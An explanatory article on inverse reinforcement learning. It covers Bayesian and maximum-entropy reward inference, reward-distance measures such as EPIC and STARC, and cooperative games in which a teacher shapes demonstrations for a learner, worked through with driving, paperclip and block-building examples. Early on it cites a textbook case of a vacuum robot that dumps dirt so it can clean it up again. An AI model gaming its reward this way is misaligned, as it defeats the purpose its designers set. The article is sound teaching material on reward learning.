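# Can reward weights be trusted when the teacher shapes demonstrations around the way the learner infers them?

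## How does a machine infer reward weights from a demonstration?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for working out what someone wants from a record of what they did. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which gives a number to each situation or action, and a machine learns to behave in a way that maximizes the total. IRL is called inverse because it starts from the behaviour and looks for the reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem an early formal treatment in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which defines the task as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior".

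Machines infer rewards from demonstrations because reward functions are hard to write by hand. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot is rewarded each time it cleans up dirt, so its best plan is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again. Driving poses a milder version of the same problem. Good drivers trade speed against comfort and safety, but few people could say exactly how they do it, which is why Abbeel and Ng chose driving as an example in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. People can, however, drive while a machine records them. The person who gives the demonstration and knows the true reward is the teacher, and the machine that infers the reward is the learner.

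### A drive to the station

Suppose a woman drives to the station every morning and has two routes. The back streets take 10 minutes and six turns. The main road takes 12 minutes and has no turns. Minutes and turns are features here, measurable properties of a situation or a path that might matter to her. The usual assumption in IRL is that the reward is a weighted sum of features:

$$r_\theta = \theta_1 \times \text{minutes} + \theta_2 \times \text{turns}$$

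The numbers θ are the reward weights. If each minute lowers a route's score by 1 (θ₁ = −1) and each turn lowers it by 0.5 (θ₂ = −0.5), the back streets score −13 and the main road −12, so she should take the main road. If she doesn't mind turning (θ₂ = 0), the scores are −10 and −12, so she should take the back streets.

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every situation she might face. A demonstration records only the situations she met and what she did in them, in this case on one trip. The learner has to infer the weights from that trip, the map and the features.

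In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) inferred reward weights from location data covering more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers over 12 weeks. They described each route by 22 counts, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns, and fitted one shared set of weights, which they could read as penalties in seconds. On trips held back from the fitting, the route the model rated most likely shared about 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72% for a model that predicted the fastest route.

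Unlike a copy of the driver's moves, reward weights carry over to new roads. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to cross a city. At an intersection the expert never visited, a memorised "turn right here" doesn't help, but the robot can still plan a route if it has learned a preference for fast roads with few stop signs.

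### From behaviour to weights by Bayes' rule

One trip along the main road is not enough to determine what the driver wants. She may hate turns, or she may have been too tired to choose her route carefully. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir therefore have the learner keep a probability for every candidate reward instead of choosing one.

The learner begins with a prior, the probabilities it gives to different weights before it sees any demonstration. For the station drive, suppose the learner knows the penalty for each minute and gives equal probability to two possible penalties for each turn, zero and half a unit.

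Next comes the teacher model, the learner's assumption about how likely each demonstration is under each possible reward. No inference can start without one, because behaviour is evidence about wants only if something connects the two. The standard choice is the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value:

$$P(a \mid s, \theta) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q_\theta(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q_\theta(s,a'))}$$

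Here Q is the total reward that the teacher can expect if she takes action *a* in situation *s* and acts optimally from then on. The parameter β, often called the rationality coefficient, says how reliably she picks the better action. At β = 0 she chooses at random and her behaviour carries no information about θ. As β grows without limit she never makes a mistake. In between she errs sometimes, and cheap errors are more common than expensive ones. (Ramachandran and Amir write this parameter as α and describe it as the learner's degree of confidence in the expert.)

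With β = 1, a driver who doesn't mind turns would take the main road about 12% of the time, and a driver who dislikes them about 73% of the time. Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's prior probability by the probability it gave to what happened, then rescales so that the results sum to one:

$$P(\theta \mid \text{demonstration}) \propto P(\text{demonstration} \mid \theta)\, P(\theta)$$

After one trip along the main road, the resulting posterior gives 86% probability to the candidate in which turns are costly, and the average weight on a turn has moved from −0.25 to −0.43. More trips would sharpen the posterior further. Ramachandran and Amir prove that a learner that must act on a single set of weights minimises its expected loss by following the policy that is optimal for the posterior's average reward.

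The derivation rests on two stated assumptions about the expert. The first is that she is trying to maximise her total reward, and so is not, say, exploring. The second is that her policy is fixed, so it does not change with what she did or observed earlier. The second assumption lets the learner treat each action as separate evidence and multiply the probabilities together. It is reasonable enough for a commuter whom a machine happens to record, but someone who watches the learner's progress and adjusts her next demonstration accordingly would violate it.

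### Matching feature counts

The taxi study used a different method, maximum-entropy IRL. It totals each feature, such as minutes or turns, along each demonstrated path and averages those totals across paths. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains that a learner whose own driving has the same averages earns the same average reward as the teacher whatever the true weights are, because a path's reward is a weighted sum of its feature totals. Many distributions over paths match those averages, so the method picks the most spread-out one, which has the highest entropy, to avoid adding preferences that the data don't support. In that distribution, a path's probability is proportional to exp(θᵀf), where θ is the list of weights and f is the list of the path's feature totals. If the current weights produce more turns on average than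 the teacher made, the algorithm lowers the weight on turns, and it keeps adjusting the weights until the predicted and demonstrated averages agree.

Both methods assume that the teacher makes random mistakes but is exponentially more likely to choose better options. Bayesian IRL produces a distribution over rewards, while the maximum-entropy method produces a single best estimate. Gleave and Toyer note that Bayesian IRL has been hard to scale beyond small problems, while methods derived from the maximum-entropy approach have learned rewards for simulated robots with continuous movements. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) extends the maximum-entropy principle to games with very large populations of players. Chatbot training uses a closely related model. When a person picks the better of two outputs, the usual model of that choice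 is the same exponential formula with only two options, as Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) explain in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*.

### How much the teacher model contributes

The arithmetic of the station drive suggests that the inferred weights depend on β as well as on the driver's behaviour. With the same trip and the same 50% prior, the posterior for costly turns is 54% at β = 0.1 and more than 99.99% at β = 5.

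Besides β, a designer has to choose whether the Boltzmann rule applies to whole paths or to each decision at a junction. Ziebart and colleagues describe a small map on which three equally good paths lead from A to B. One path is separate from the start, and the other two share a first stretch before they split. If the rule applies to whole paths, each has a probability of one third. If it applies to each decision, as in Ramachandran and Amir's model, the separate path gets 50% and the others 25% each. If drivers really do split 50/25/25, a learner with the junction-by-junction model infers no preference among the paths. A learner with the whole-path model can explain the same data only by assigning the separate path extra reward (about 0.7 units, if its features allow the difference), and it will then favour similar roads elsewhere.

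Beyond these fairly technical disagreements about noise, there is a larger one about what the teacher was trying to do. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, imagine a learner that knows it may walk on pavement and has to find out from one demonstration whether grass is allowed too. The teacher walks on the pavement. If she is simply getting where she is going, she would be equally likely to take either surface if grass were allowed. Her choice of pavement is then weak evidence against grass, and from an even prior the probability that grass is allowed falls from one half to one third. If she is instead trying to show the learner the rules, she would have walked on the grass had it been allowed, so the probability falls to zero.

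Both learners see the same footsteps, but one concludes that grass is probably off limits while the other is certain of it. A designer can't tell which learner is right without knowing something about the teacher that the footsteps don't show.

### Teacher and learner as players in one game

Whether a teacher bothers to make the point depends on what she gains from it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalized that question as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), also called an assistance game, in which a human and a robot act in the same world and see each other's actions. Both receive the same reward at every step, and the reward depends on parameters θ. At the start, θ and the initial situation are drawn from a prior that both players know. Only the human observes θ, so the robot has to infer it from what the human does.

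The human and the robot share a payoff, so the robot has a fixed aim from the start, which is to maximise the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. It is not supposed to adopt her desires as its own (a machine that watches someone make coffee every morning should not come to want coffee). Since the human collects reward from the robot's later actions as well as her own, she has a reason to teach it, even though the game has no explicit rule about teaching. Ordinary IRL is a special case of this game. It is the robot's best response, the policy that does best against a given policy of the other player, when the human acts as if the robot were not there. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting that way is not always the human's best response to a robot that uses IRL.

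Milli and Dragan turn this back-and-forth into a ladder of roles. Four of them are enough for most of the debate:

- The literal teacher, H0, acts well by the true reward, with some noise, and ignores what the learner will infer. The probability that she gives a demonstration is proportional to the exponential of its reward.
- The literal learner, R0, applies Bayes' rule on the assumption that its teacher is H0. Standard IRL is a literal learner.
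- The pedagogic teacher, H1, picks demonstrations that lead R0 to the true reward. In the simplest version, she gives each demonstration with a probability proportional to the probability that R0 would assign to the true reward after seeing it.
- The pragmatic learner, R1, applies Bayes' rule on the assumption that its teacher is H1. (Milli and Dragan call it the "pedagogic robot".)

In principle the ladder continues with an H2 who teaches R1, and so on. In the grass story, the teacher always walked on the grass if it was allowed. Under the proportional rule for H1, she would do so only three times out of four, so R1, on seeing her take the pavement, would put the probability that grass is allowed at one in five instead of zero. How much R1 infers from her choice therefore depends on which teaching rule someone chooses to assume.

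H1 is an example of a strategic teacher, someone who chooses demonstrations with the learner's inference in mind. In a CIRL game, she wants the learner to understand her because she loses reward whenever it acts on a mistaken idea of θ. Outside a CIRL game, a strategic teacher may want to mislead the learner. For example, a driver who knows that a navigation service learns from his trips might avoid his favourite shortcut on days when the service is recording, to keep other cars off it. The definition of CIRL excludes him because it requires the teacher and learner to share a single reward.

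Either teacher creates the same problem for a literal learner. The learner infers reward weights by assuming that people behave in a certain way, but people who know about this assumption have reason to behave differently. If the teacher does, the assumption is false and the weights may be wrong.

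## What would it mean for inferred weights to be accurate?

Calling inferred weights accurate can mean any of four things. The strongest claim is that they equal the teacher's own weights. A weaker claim is that they equal hers except for differences that could never affect a choice. The other two claims are about behaviour. One is that a machine acting on the weights serves the teacher well on the task it learned from, and the other is that it would also serve her well on other tasks, such as driving on roads that neither of them has seen. Weights can easily be accurate in one of these senses but not in another, as the example of the driver with two routes to the station shows.

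### Changes that never affect a choice

Suppose one person's weights are 1 for each kilometre of scenery and −2 for each toll booth, and another's are 10 and −20. Both would pay a toll for three kilometres of scenery but not for one. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number rescales the routes' total rewards but keeps them in the same order.

A driver's mistakes don't reveal the scale of her weights, even though the Boltzmann model predicts fewer mistakes as the stakes grow. The model's predictions depend only on the product of β and the reward. Weights of 10 and −20 with β = 1 predict exactly the same behaviour as weights of 1 and −2 with β = 10, so the learner gets its scale from whatever β the designer chose. That does no harm when the machine plans one person's route, but it would matter if the machine had to weigh her wishes against a passenger's.

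The other harmless change is less obvious. Give every place *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and adjust the reward for each move by the potentials at its two ends:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here *a* is the action, *s′* is the place it leads to, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. The adjustment is known as potential shaping. Take γ = 1 and let each place's potential be minus its distance from the station in kilometres. The shaped reward then pays the driver one unit for every kilometre she gains and takes one back for every kilometre she loses. If she lives 6 km away, every route pays 6 extra in total, however it winds. The back streets go from −13 to −7 and the main road from −12 to −6, so she still takes the main road. A learner could put a weight of 1 on "kilometres closer to the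 station", where she puts none, and never misjudge a route there. (This works because every trip starts and ends at the same places. On endless journeys with γ below 1, discounting takes care of the end.)

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) defines two rewards as equivalent if scaling and shaping turn one into the other. Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies whatever the environment's transition dynamics. The paper cites a 1999 proof by Ng, Harada and Russell that any addition except shaping changes the optimal policies for some reward in some environment.

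If the environment never changes, two rewards can differ in one more harmless way. Suppose a drawbridge on her route is up half the time. A reward that subtracts 4 when the bridge is up and nothing when it is down has the same expected value as one that subtracts 2 either way. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) call this S′-redistribution in *STARC*, which builds on a proof that two rewards rank all policies identically in a given environment exactly when some mix of scaling, shaping and redistribution turns one into the other. But the two drawbridge rewards are equivalent only if the bridge is up half the time. If it is up nine times in ten, the first subtracts 3.6 on average and the second still subtracts 2.

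### Weights that the demonstration leaves open

Other differences matter, but the learner still can't resolve them from the demonstration. Suppose the reward also has a weight on tolls, and no route to the station has a toll. Every possible toll weight gives the observed trip the same probability, so if the prior treats the weights as independent, the learner's posterior for the toll weight is the same as its prior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave every weight in their navigation experiment a uniform prior between −1 and 1. With that prior, the average toll weight would stay at zero, and a learner acting on the average would send the driver down a toll motorway to save a minute. The maximum-entropy method has no explicit prior on the weights but has the same problem. The predicted and demonstrated toll counts are both zero, so the algorithm never moves the toll weight from its starting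 value.

Her route is evidence about a feature's weight only if the routes she could have taken differ in that feature. If there had been a toll road and she had driven around it, the detour would be evidence of how she weighs tolls, even though she never paid one.

Demonstrations may also determine only a combination of two weights. The learner in the station example knew the penalty for each minute in advance. Without that knowledge, it would have to infer both weights from a single comparison between two routes. The main road takes two minutes more and has six fewer turns, so its advantage is 2θ₁ − 6θ₂, which is 1 under the true weights of −1 per minute and −0.5 per turn. However many mornings the learner watched the driver, with β known to be 1, it could work out only that the advantage is 1. Weights of 0.5 per minute and 0 per turn fit just as well, though they would mean that she enjoys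 time in the car and doesn't mind turning. This is a failure of identifiability, which means that even unlimited data of this kind would not single out the true reward.

### Three ways to score an error

The most direct measure is the Euclidean distance between the true and the inferred weights, the square root of the summed squared differences. The next compares predictions. If *p* is the probability of each path under the true weights and *q* its probability under the inferred ones, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

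$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{\text{paths}} p \log \frac{p}{q}$$

It is zero only if the two sets of weights predict the same mix of paths. Regret is the true reward that the teacher loses when the machine acts on the inferred weights:

$$\text{regret} = J_\theta(\pi_\theta) - J_\theta(\pi_{\hat\theta})$$

where J_θ is the expected total under the true weights θ, and the two policies are the best ones for the true and for the inferred weights.

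The table below gives three wrong answers for the driver whose true weights are −1 and −0.5. The last column covers a different trip, to the hospital, where she can take a 10-minute route with two turns or a 14-minute route with none. She would take the 10-minute route.

| Inferred weights (minute, turn) | Euclidean distance | Divergence, station (β = 1) | Regret, station | Regret, hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
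| −10, −5 | 10.06 | 2.11 | 0 | 0 |
| −1, −0.3 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0 | 1.58 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The weights furthest from hers always choose the routes she would want, because they are her own weights multiplied by ten. The weights closest to hers send her down the back streets every morning. The weights that perfectly predict her drive to the station take her the long way to the hospital. So it is not very surprising that the three measures agreed only weakly when Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used all of them in one experiment.

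How accurately a learner can infer weights depends partly on how the person makes mistakes. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study a machine that watches someone who is still finding out what she likes, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before she settles on thrillers. If the machine can assume only that her average loss per choice shrinks towards zero, it can keep its own average regret low by simply treating her latest choice as her favourite. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee that the divergence or the distance between the rewards will also be low. Her choices may show which option she likes best but not how much more she likes it than the others.

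The learner can recover more if her choices follow the Boltzmann pattern with a known β. An algorithm that counts how often she picks each film can then recover the rewards up to an added constant, because a film she picks nearly as often as her favourite must be nearly as good. The learner infers the size of a preference from how often she makes mistakes. This more ambitious claim to accuracy needs a more specific assumption about the teacher, so it is more vulnerable if her apparent mistakes are deliberate choices meant to tell the learner something.

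### Distances that ignore harmless differences

A machine can have low regret on one task by luck, even if it has learned the wrong preferences. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a machine that has learned the order A, C, B. The machine correctly goes to A, but if A is closed, it goes to C, the user's last choice. They designed Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) to detect such errors in advance while ignoring differences in reward scaling and shaping.

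EPIC first strips out shaping. It adjusts the reward for each move by the average reward for leaving the places at its two ends:

$$R_{\text{adjusted}}(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\, m(s') - \gamma\,\bar{m}$$

Here *m*(*s*) is the average reward for leaving *s* by a random action to a random place, and m̄ is the average of *m* over all places. If shaping raises the potential of a place by 1, the reward for every move out of that place falls by 1. The average for that place also falls by 1, so subtracting it cancels the change. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a large sample of moves and defines the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). Correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards, so equivalent rewards are at distance 0 and exactly opposite ones are at distance 1.

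The distance *D* puts a ceiling on regret:

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D$$

‖R‖₂ is the overall size of the true reward. K is large if the sample of moves underrepresents those that the two optimal policies make. The bound applies to environments the learner has never seen, as long as the sample includes the moves that matter there.

Gleave and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze by learning rewards with the wall in one position and then moving the wall. A reward learned from comparisons between pairs of paths was about 0.07 away from the true reward, and new policies trained on it in the changed maze scored −5.0 on average, no worse than policies trained on the true reward (−6.6). A reward learned by adversarial IRL, a descendant of the maximum-entropy method, was 0.57 away, and new policies trained on it scored −22.7. Judging this reward by the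 policy that adversarial IRL trains alongside it would have been misleading. That policy scored −5.4 in the original maze, but new policies trained on the same reward in the same maze scored −27.3.

EPIC can also miss errors, depending on which moves it is measured on. One test used a reward designed to show this. It matched the true reward everywhere except at one spot behind the wall, where it offered a bigger prize than the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.00005 when measured on an expert's paths and 0.40 on a mixture of expert and random paths, and policies trained on this reward did very badly. A distance measured only on the moves that the teacher demonstrates will miss errors in whatever her demonstrations leave out. Sampling every move would solve this, but *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) points out that the exact calculation is feasible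 only in small environments.

Skalse and colleagues object that EPIC's ceiling compares regret with the overall size of the reward, which can be huge even when very little of it depends on what anyone does. On the station drive, the routes score −12 and −13. A regret of 1 looks small beside those totals, but it means the machine has made the worst choice available. They also prove that two rewards can have a positive EPIC distance even when they rank every policy identically, so a positive distance doesn't show that anything is wrong.

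Their alternative is a family of distances called Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC). One version scores each action by how much better it is, on average, than following some fixed reference policy. That removes shaping and redistribution together. It then divides by the size of the result to remove scale, and measures the distance *d* between what is left. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way. Let R₁ be the true reward and R₂ the inferred one, with J₁ and J₂ the expected totals under each. For any two policies such that J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁), so that the inferred reward favours a switch from π₁ to π₂ or is indifferent to it,

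$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U \left(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\right) d(R_1,R_2)$$

where U is a constant. The loss is now a share of everything that was at stake. Skalse and colleagues prove a matching lower bound as well, so a large distance guarantees that some switch of this kind would be costly. Over 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.86 for this version of STARC and 0.78 for EPIC. Estimates in larger environments are rougher. For a simulated robot arm, sampling put a distance of 0.9 between two rewards whose true distance is 0, although it still ranked the test rewards in the expected order.

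The tighter guarantee holds for only one environment at a time. Gleave and colleagues observe that if every action led to a random place, all policies would do equally well and regret would be zero for any reward, so no distance can set a lower bound on regret that holds in every environment. STARC therefore suits a claim about a known set of roads, while EPIC gives a looser assurance about roads that may change. Both need the true reward for comparison, and outside a benchmark usually only the teacher has it.

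### Accurate enough for the decision

A learner that only wants to act well may not need the true weights. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, work this out for a learner whose choices change the behaviour it is learning from. In their setting, a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds to it by the Boltzmann rule. Their running example is a ranger service that plans patrols and poachers who react to them. The leader knows its own reward but has to infer the follower's weights, and its loss is the Stackelberg sub-optimality:

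$$\text{SubOpt}(\hat\mu) = \max_{\mu} J(\mu) - J(\hat\mu)$$

J(μ) is what the leader earns with policy μ once the real follower has responded, and μ̂ is the policy that looks best under the inferred weights. Strategic identifiability, in the paper's sense, is about whether behaviour contains enough information to make this loss small. The inferred reward has to predict well enough how the follower would respond to a new policy, but it doesn't have to equal the true one.

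Even this weaker goal can be impossible to achieve. Bergerault and colleagues prove that if the leader never varies its policy, there are games in which no amount of data will reliably bring the loss below a fixed level. Their proof uses two leader actions and two follower actions, which can be restated as a choice between two valleys. A ranger divides her time evenly between a north and a south valley, and so do the poachers. They may be avoiding her, or they may be trailing her to find the animals. Either motive predicts an even split when she patrols evenly, so she can't tell which is true even from ten years of records. She wants the poachers in the north valley, where she has cameras, so she should patrol the north if they trail her and the south if they avoid her. With the poachers' rationality coefficient at 1, acting on the right guess brings them north 62% of the time, and acting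 on the wrong one 38%. If she didn't care which valley they used, either guess would be accurate enough.

A few weeks of patrolling only the north would help her, whereas more years of the same patrol would not. Bergerault and colleagues give an algorithm that chooses each policy to learn about the follower's weights from his response. After a warm-up phase, its expected loss falls in proportion to √(*d*/*K*), where *d* is the number of features and *K* the number of responses observed. They prove that no algorithm can beat that rate by more than logarithmic factors. The warm-up can be long, because the length their proof requires grows exponentially with the follower's rationality and the size of his weights.

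The guarantee also assumes a literal follower. A poacher who knew about the algorithm could trail the ranger all through the learning phase and avoid her afterwards.

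## Why would a helpful person demonstrate something other than the best behaviour?

A person who wants a learner to succeed may have good reason not to behave as it expects, just as a poacher who wants a ranger to fail has reason to hide his motives. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of making coffee in front of a robot. Someone making a cup as efficiently as possible has no reason to open the cupboard where she keeps the spare coffee, so the robot doesn't learn where it is. A good teacher would open the cupboard, even though she doesn't need the spare coffee for this cup. If the robot assumes she is only trying to make coffee quickly, it will misinterpret this extra step.

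Their proof that this can happen in a CIRL game uses an example small enough to work by hand.

### Paperclips and staples

A person and a robot make office supplies. The person is the teacher and goes first. She can make two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. The robot is the learner. It watches her and then works alone, making 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Only she knows θ, and the learner starts with a uniform prior over θ between 0 and 1. Both players receive the total value of everything they make. This is a CIRL game with a learning phase followed by a deployment phase.

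When the learner's turn comes, it has nothing more to find out about θ, and the value of any output is linear in θ, so only the average value of θ matters. Suppose the learner thinks θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1/3. Ninety staples are then worth 75 on average, the same as if θ were known to be 1/6. Under the paper's Theorem 2, the learner's best policy in the deployment phase is always the one that maximises reward for its mean estimate of θ. The theorem extends Ramachandran and Amir's result about acting on the posterior's average reward. It would not apply if the learner could still ask a question, because the value of asking depends on how uncertain the learner is.

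Now suppose the learner is literal, so it expects the teacher to make whatever is worth most on her own turn. Two staples are worth 2(1 − θ), one staple and one paperclip are worth 1, and two paperclips are worth 2θ. An expert would make two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. At 0.5 all three options are worth the same, and the expert in the example makes one of each.

| Teacher makes | Literal learner infers | Learner makes | Total value of both turns |
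|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | θ below 0.5, mean 0.25 | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| 1 of each | θ = 0.5 | 50 of each | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | θ above 0.5, mean 0.75 | 90 paperclips | 92θ |

If a teacher with θ = 0.49 makes two staples, they are worth 1.02, and the learner then makes 90 staples worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the learner then makes 50 of each, worth 50. She should therefore make one of each, because the total is 51 rather than 46.92.

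She is indifferent between staples and one of each when

$$92(1-\theta) = 51, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \tfrac{41}{92} \approx 0.446$$

By symmetry, she is indifferent between making only paperclips and making one of each at θ = 51/92, or about 0.554. Her best response is to make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, whereas an expert would do so only at θ = 0.5. This proves Theorem 3, that in some games of this kind the teacher's best response to a learner that expects expert demonstrations is not an expert demonstration.

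The two strategies are also stable together. If the learner found out how she chooses, its mean estimate after seeing two staples would fall from 0.25 to about 0.22, and after seeing one of each it would stay at 0.5. The learner would still make the same things, so neither player would have a reason to change strategy.

Theorem 3 shows only that such games exist, and in this one the average benefit of teaching is small. Averaged over the prior, an expert and a literal learner earn 69.00, and with the best-responding teacher they earn 69.27. If the learner knew θ from the start, they would earn 69.28, so teaching achieves nearly all of the possible gain. (These averages are not in the paper but follow from its numbers.) The average gain is small because the teacher departs from expert behaviour for only 11% of the possible values of θ, but for values very close to 0.5 she gains almost 5.

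Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations "optimized for fast learning" rather than for maximum reward. They warn that wrong assumptions about how users behave are a notorious source of software bugs, and cite an investigation of accidents with the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine.

### The right choice from the wrong weights

The teacher in this example gets the learner to do the right thing, but the learner doesn't necessarily infer the right θ. Suppose θ is 0.54. She makes one of each, and the literal learner infers that θ is exactly 0.5. This error is harmless because fifty of each are worth 50 to her, while 90 paperclips would be worth only 48.6.

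We can extend the paper's example by supposing that the learner moves to another workshop, where it has to choose between 100 paperclips and 101 staples. With θ at 0.5, it values the paperclips at 50 and the staples at 50.5, so it makes the staples. But the teacher values the staples at 46.46 and the paperclips at 54. Her demonstration was a good guide to the three options she had in mind, but it misleads the learner about these two new ones.

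Knowing the teacher's strategy would not by itself prevent this mistake. A learner that knew the strategy would conclude that θ lies between 0.446 and 0.554. The mean is still 0.5, so by Theorem 2 it would also choose the staples if it had to decide at once. But it would assign a 48% chance to the paperclips being better, and would give up as much as 2.5 units of reward to ask the teacher first. The literal learner has no doubt about θ, so it assigns no value to asking.

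### Demonstrations for a learner that matches features

In larger problems, working out the teacher's best response exactly takes too much computation, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devised an approximation for a maximum-entropy learner with a linear reward. Since such a learner tries to match the demonstrated feature totals, the teacher can work backwards. She first calculates φ_θ, the average totals that the learner would expect from someone with her true weights, and then looks for a path with similar totals. The rule for choosing an instructive demonstration is

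$$\tau = \arg\max_{\tau}\; \left[\, \theta^\top \phi(\tau) \;-\; \eta\, \lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2 \,\right]$$

where τ is a path and φ(τ) is the list of its feature totals. The first term is the reward the teacher earns along the path. The second is a penalty for looking different from what the learner expects of her, and η says how much reward she is willing to give up to avoid that. At η = 0 she is an expert who ignores the learner. Ideally the penalty would be the regret that the learner would incur after seeing the path, but that is expensive to calculate, so the squared mismatch stands in for it.

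The drive to the station shows why an expert can be hard for this kind of learner to learn from. Suppose that every morning the driver takes her best route, the main road with no turns, and that the learner already knows the penalty per minute. With any finite penalty per turn, the learner's model still gives her some chance of making a turn, so the algorithm keeps increasing the penalty. It ends up inferring that she would drive almost any distance to avoid a turn.

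With β = 1, the learner predicts that a person with her true weights will take the back streets on 27% of mornings. If she takes them one morning in four, it will infer a weight of −0.52 per turn, close to the true −0.5. She gets 1 unit less reward on each of those mornings. She has to make deliberate mistakes because the learner assumes she will make some, and would infer the wrong weight if she made none.

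Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested instructive demonstrations in a simulation of a robot on a grid. The reward at each place depended on how close it was to 3 or 10 fixed points, with one weight for each point. A simulated teacher steered the robot for the first half of the time, and the learner then acted alone, using the weights it had inferred. The researchers drew 500 sets of true weights at random and tried both an expert and an instructive demonstration with each set.

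One of their illustrations has two areas of high reward. The expert goes straight to the better one and stays there, and the learner finds out where the maximum is but little else. The instructive teacher visits both, and the learner gets a much better picture of the rewards across the grid. The averages were as follows, with lower numbers better:

| | Expert, 3 features | Instructive, 3 features | Expert, 10 features | Instructive, 10 features |
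|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| KL divergence | 5.53 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Distance between rewards | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

Instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures, with F statistics above 962. F would be close to 1 if the type of demonstration made no difference. Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when measures rise and fall together, was only 0.47.

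With 10 features, teaching reduced regret by 73%, so the learner acted much better, but the inferred reward was only 13% closer to the true one.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also varied how much noise the learner expected in the teacher's behaviour. Regret after an instructive demonstration was lowest when the learner expected a moderate amount. If the learner expects the teacher to be perfect, it can't distinguish between rewards that have the same best path, and she can't help it do so. If it expects some mistakes, she can make them deliberately to show how much she prefers one path to another. This doesn't work if the learner expects her to move at random. The designer's choice of β therefore affects how much a teacher can communicate, as well as how the learner interprets an ordinary user.

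A person can also teach by taking more care than usual. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, considers a person who tells a machine which action she prefers in a series of situations. The more careful she is, the faster the machine can learn θ from her choices, but being careful takes attention and effort. If a designer had set β from her everyday behaviour, the learner would draw weaker conclusions from her careful choices than it should.

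### When no demonstration gets through

The teachers so far could always get the learner to do roughly the right thing by giving up a little reward. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) describes a case where a literal learner does the wrong thing whatever the teacher does. A person and a robot are building a shape out of blocks. They have stacked two blocks, and each has one more to place, starting with the person. The person wants one of two shapes. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong block loses 1.

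Suppose she wants the wide shape, but the learner initially gives it a probability of only 20%. She puts her block at the side, which is the only correct move. The literal learner reasons that someone who wanted the tall shape would also have started at the side half the time, so it raises the probability of the wide shape only to one third. It then puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If she had put her block on top, the learner would have put its own at the side, which also makes the tall shape.

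Lazarski and Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling. If *b* is the learner's prior probability for the wide shape, then even with a perfectly rational teacher the probability after one block at the side can't exceed

$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

This is below one half whenever *b* is below one third. Assuming a more skilled teacher (a larger β) doesn't help, because her best move is also a perfectly good move for someone who wants the other shape.

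People who want the tall shape could solve this problem for her. They lose nothing by starting on top, and they gain if the robot sometimes makes mistakes. After seeing a block on top, the literal learner is certain that they want the tall shape, so it is more likely to place its own block correctly. With the 20% prior and β = 1 for the robot's own choices, someone who wants the tall shape can expect 1.76 by starting on top and 1.32 by starting at the side. (The paper gives the formulas but not this case.) If everyone who wants the tall shape starts on top, a block at the side can only mean the wide one. But a literal learner doesn't know about this habit, so it can't benefit from it.

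Lazarski and Fisac prove that in games where the teacher can signal every goal without giving up any reward, one round of this reasoning is enough for the pair to do as well as if the learner had known the goal from the start. In the paperclip game, though, a teacher with θ = 0.49 has to give up 0.02 in reward to be understood, and that small loss is a visible sign that she is teaching. In the block game, every move she makes is also optimal for someone working alone, so a learner can't tell that she is teaching by checking her demonstration for mistakes.

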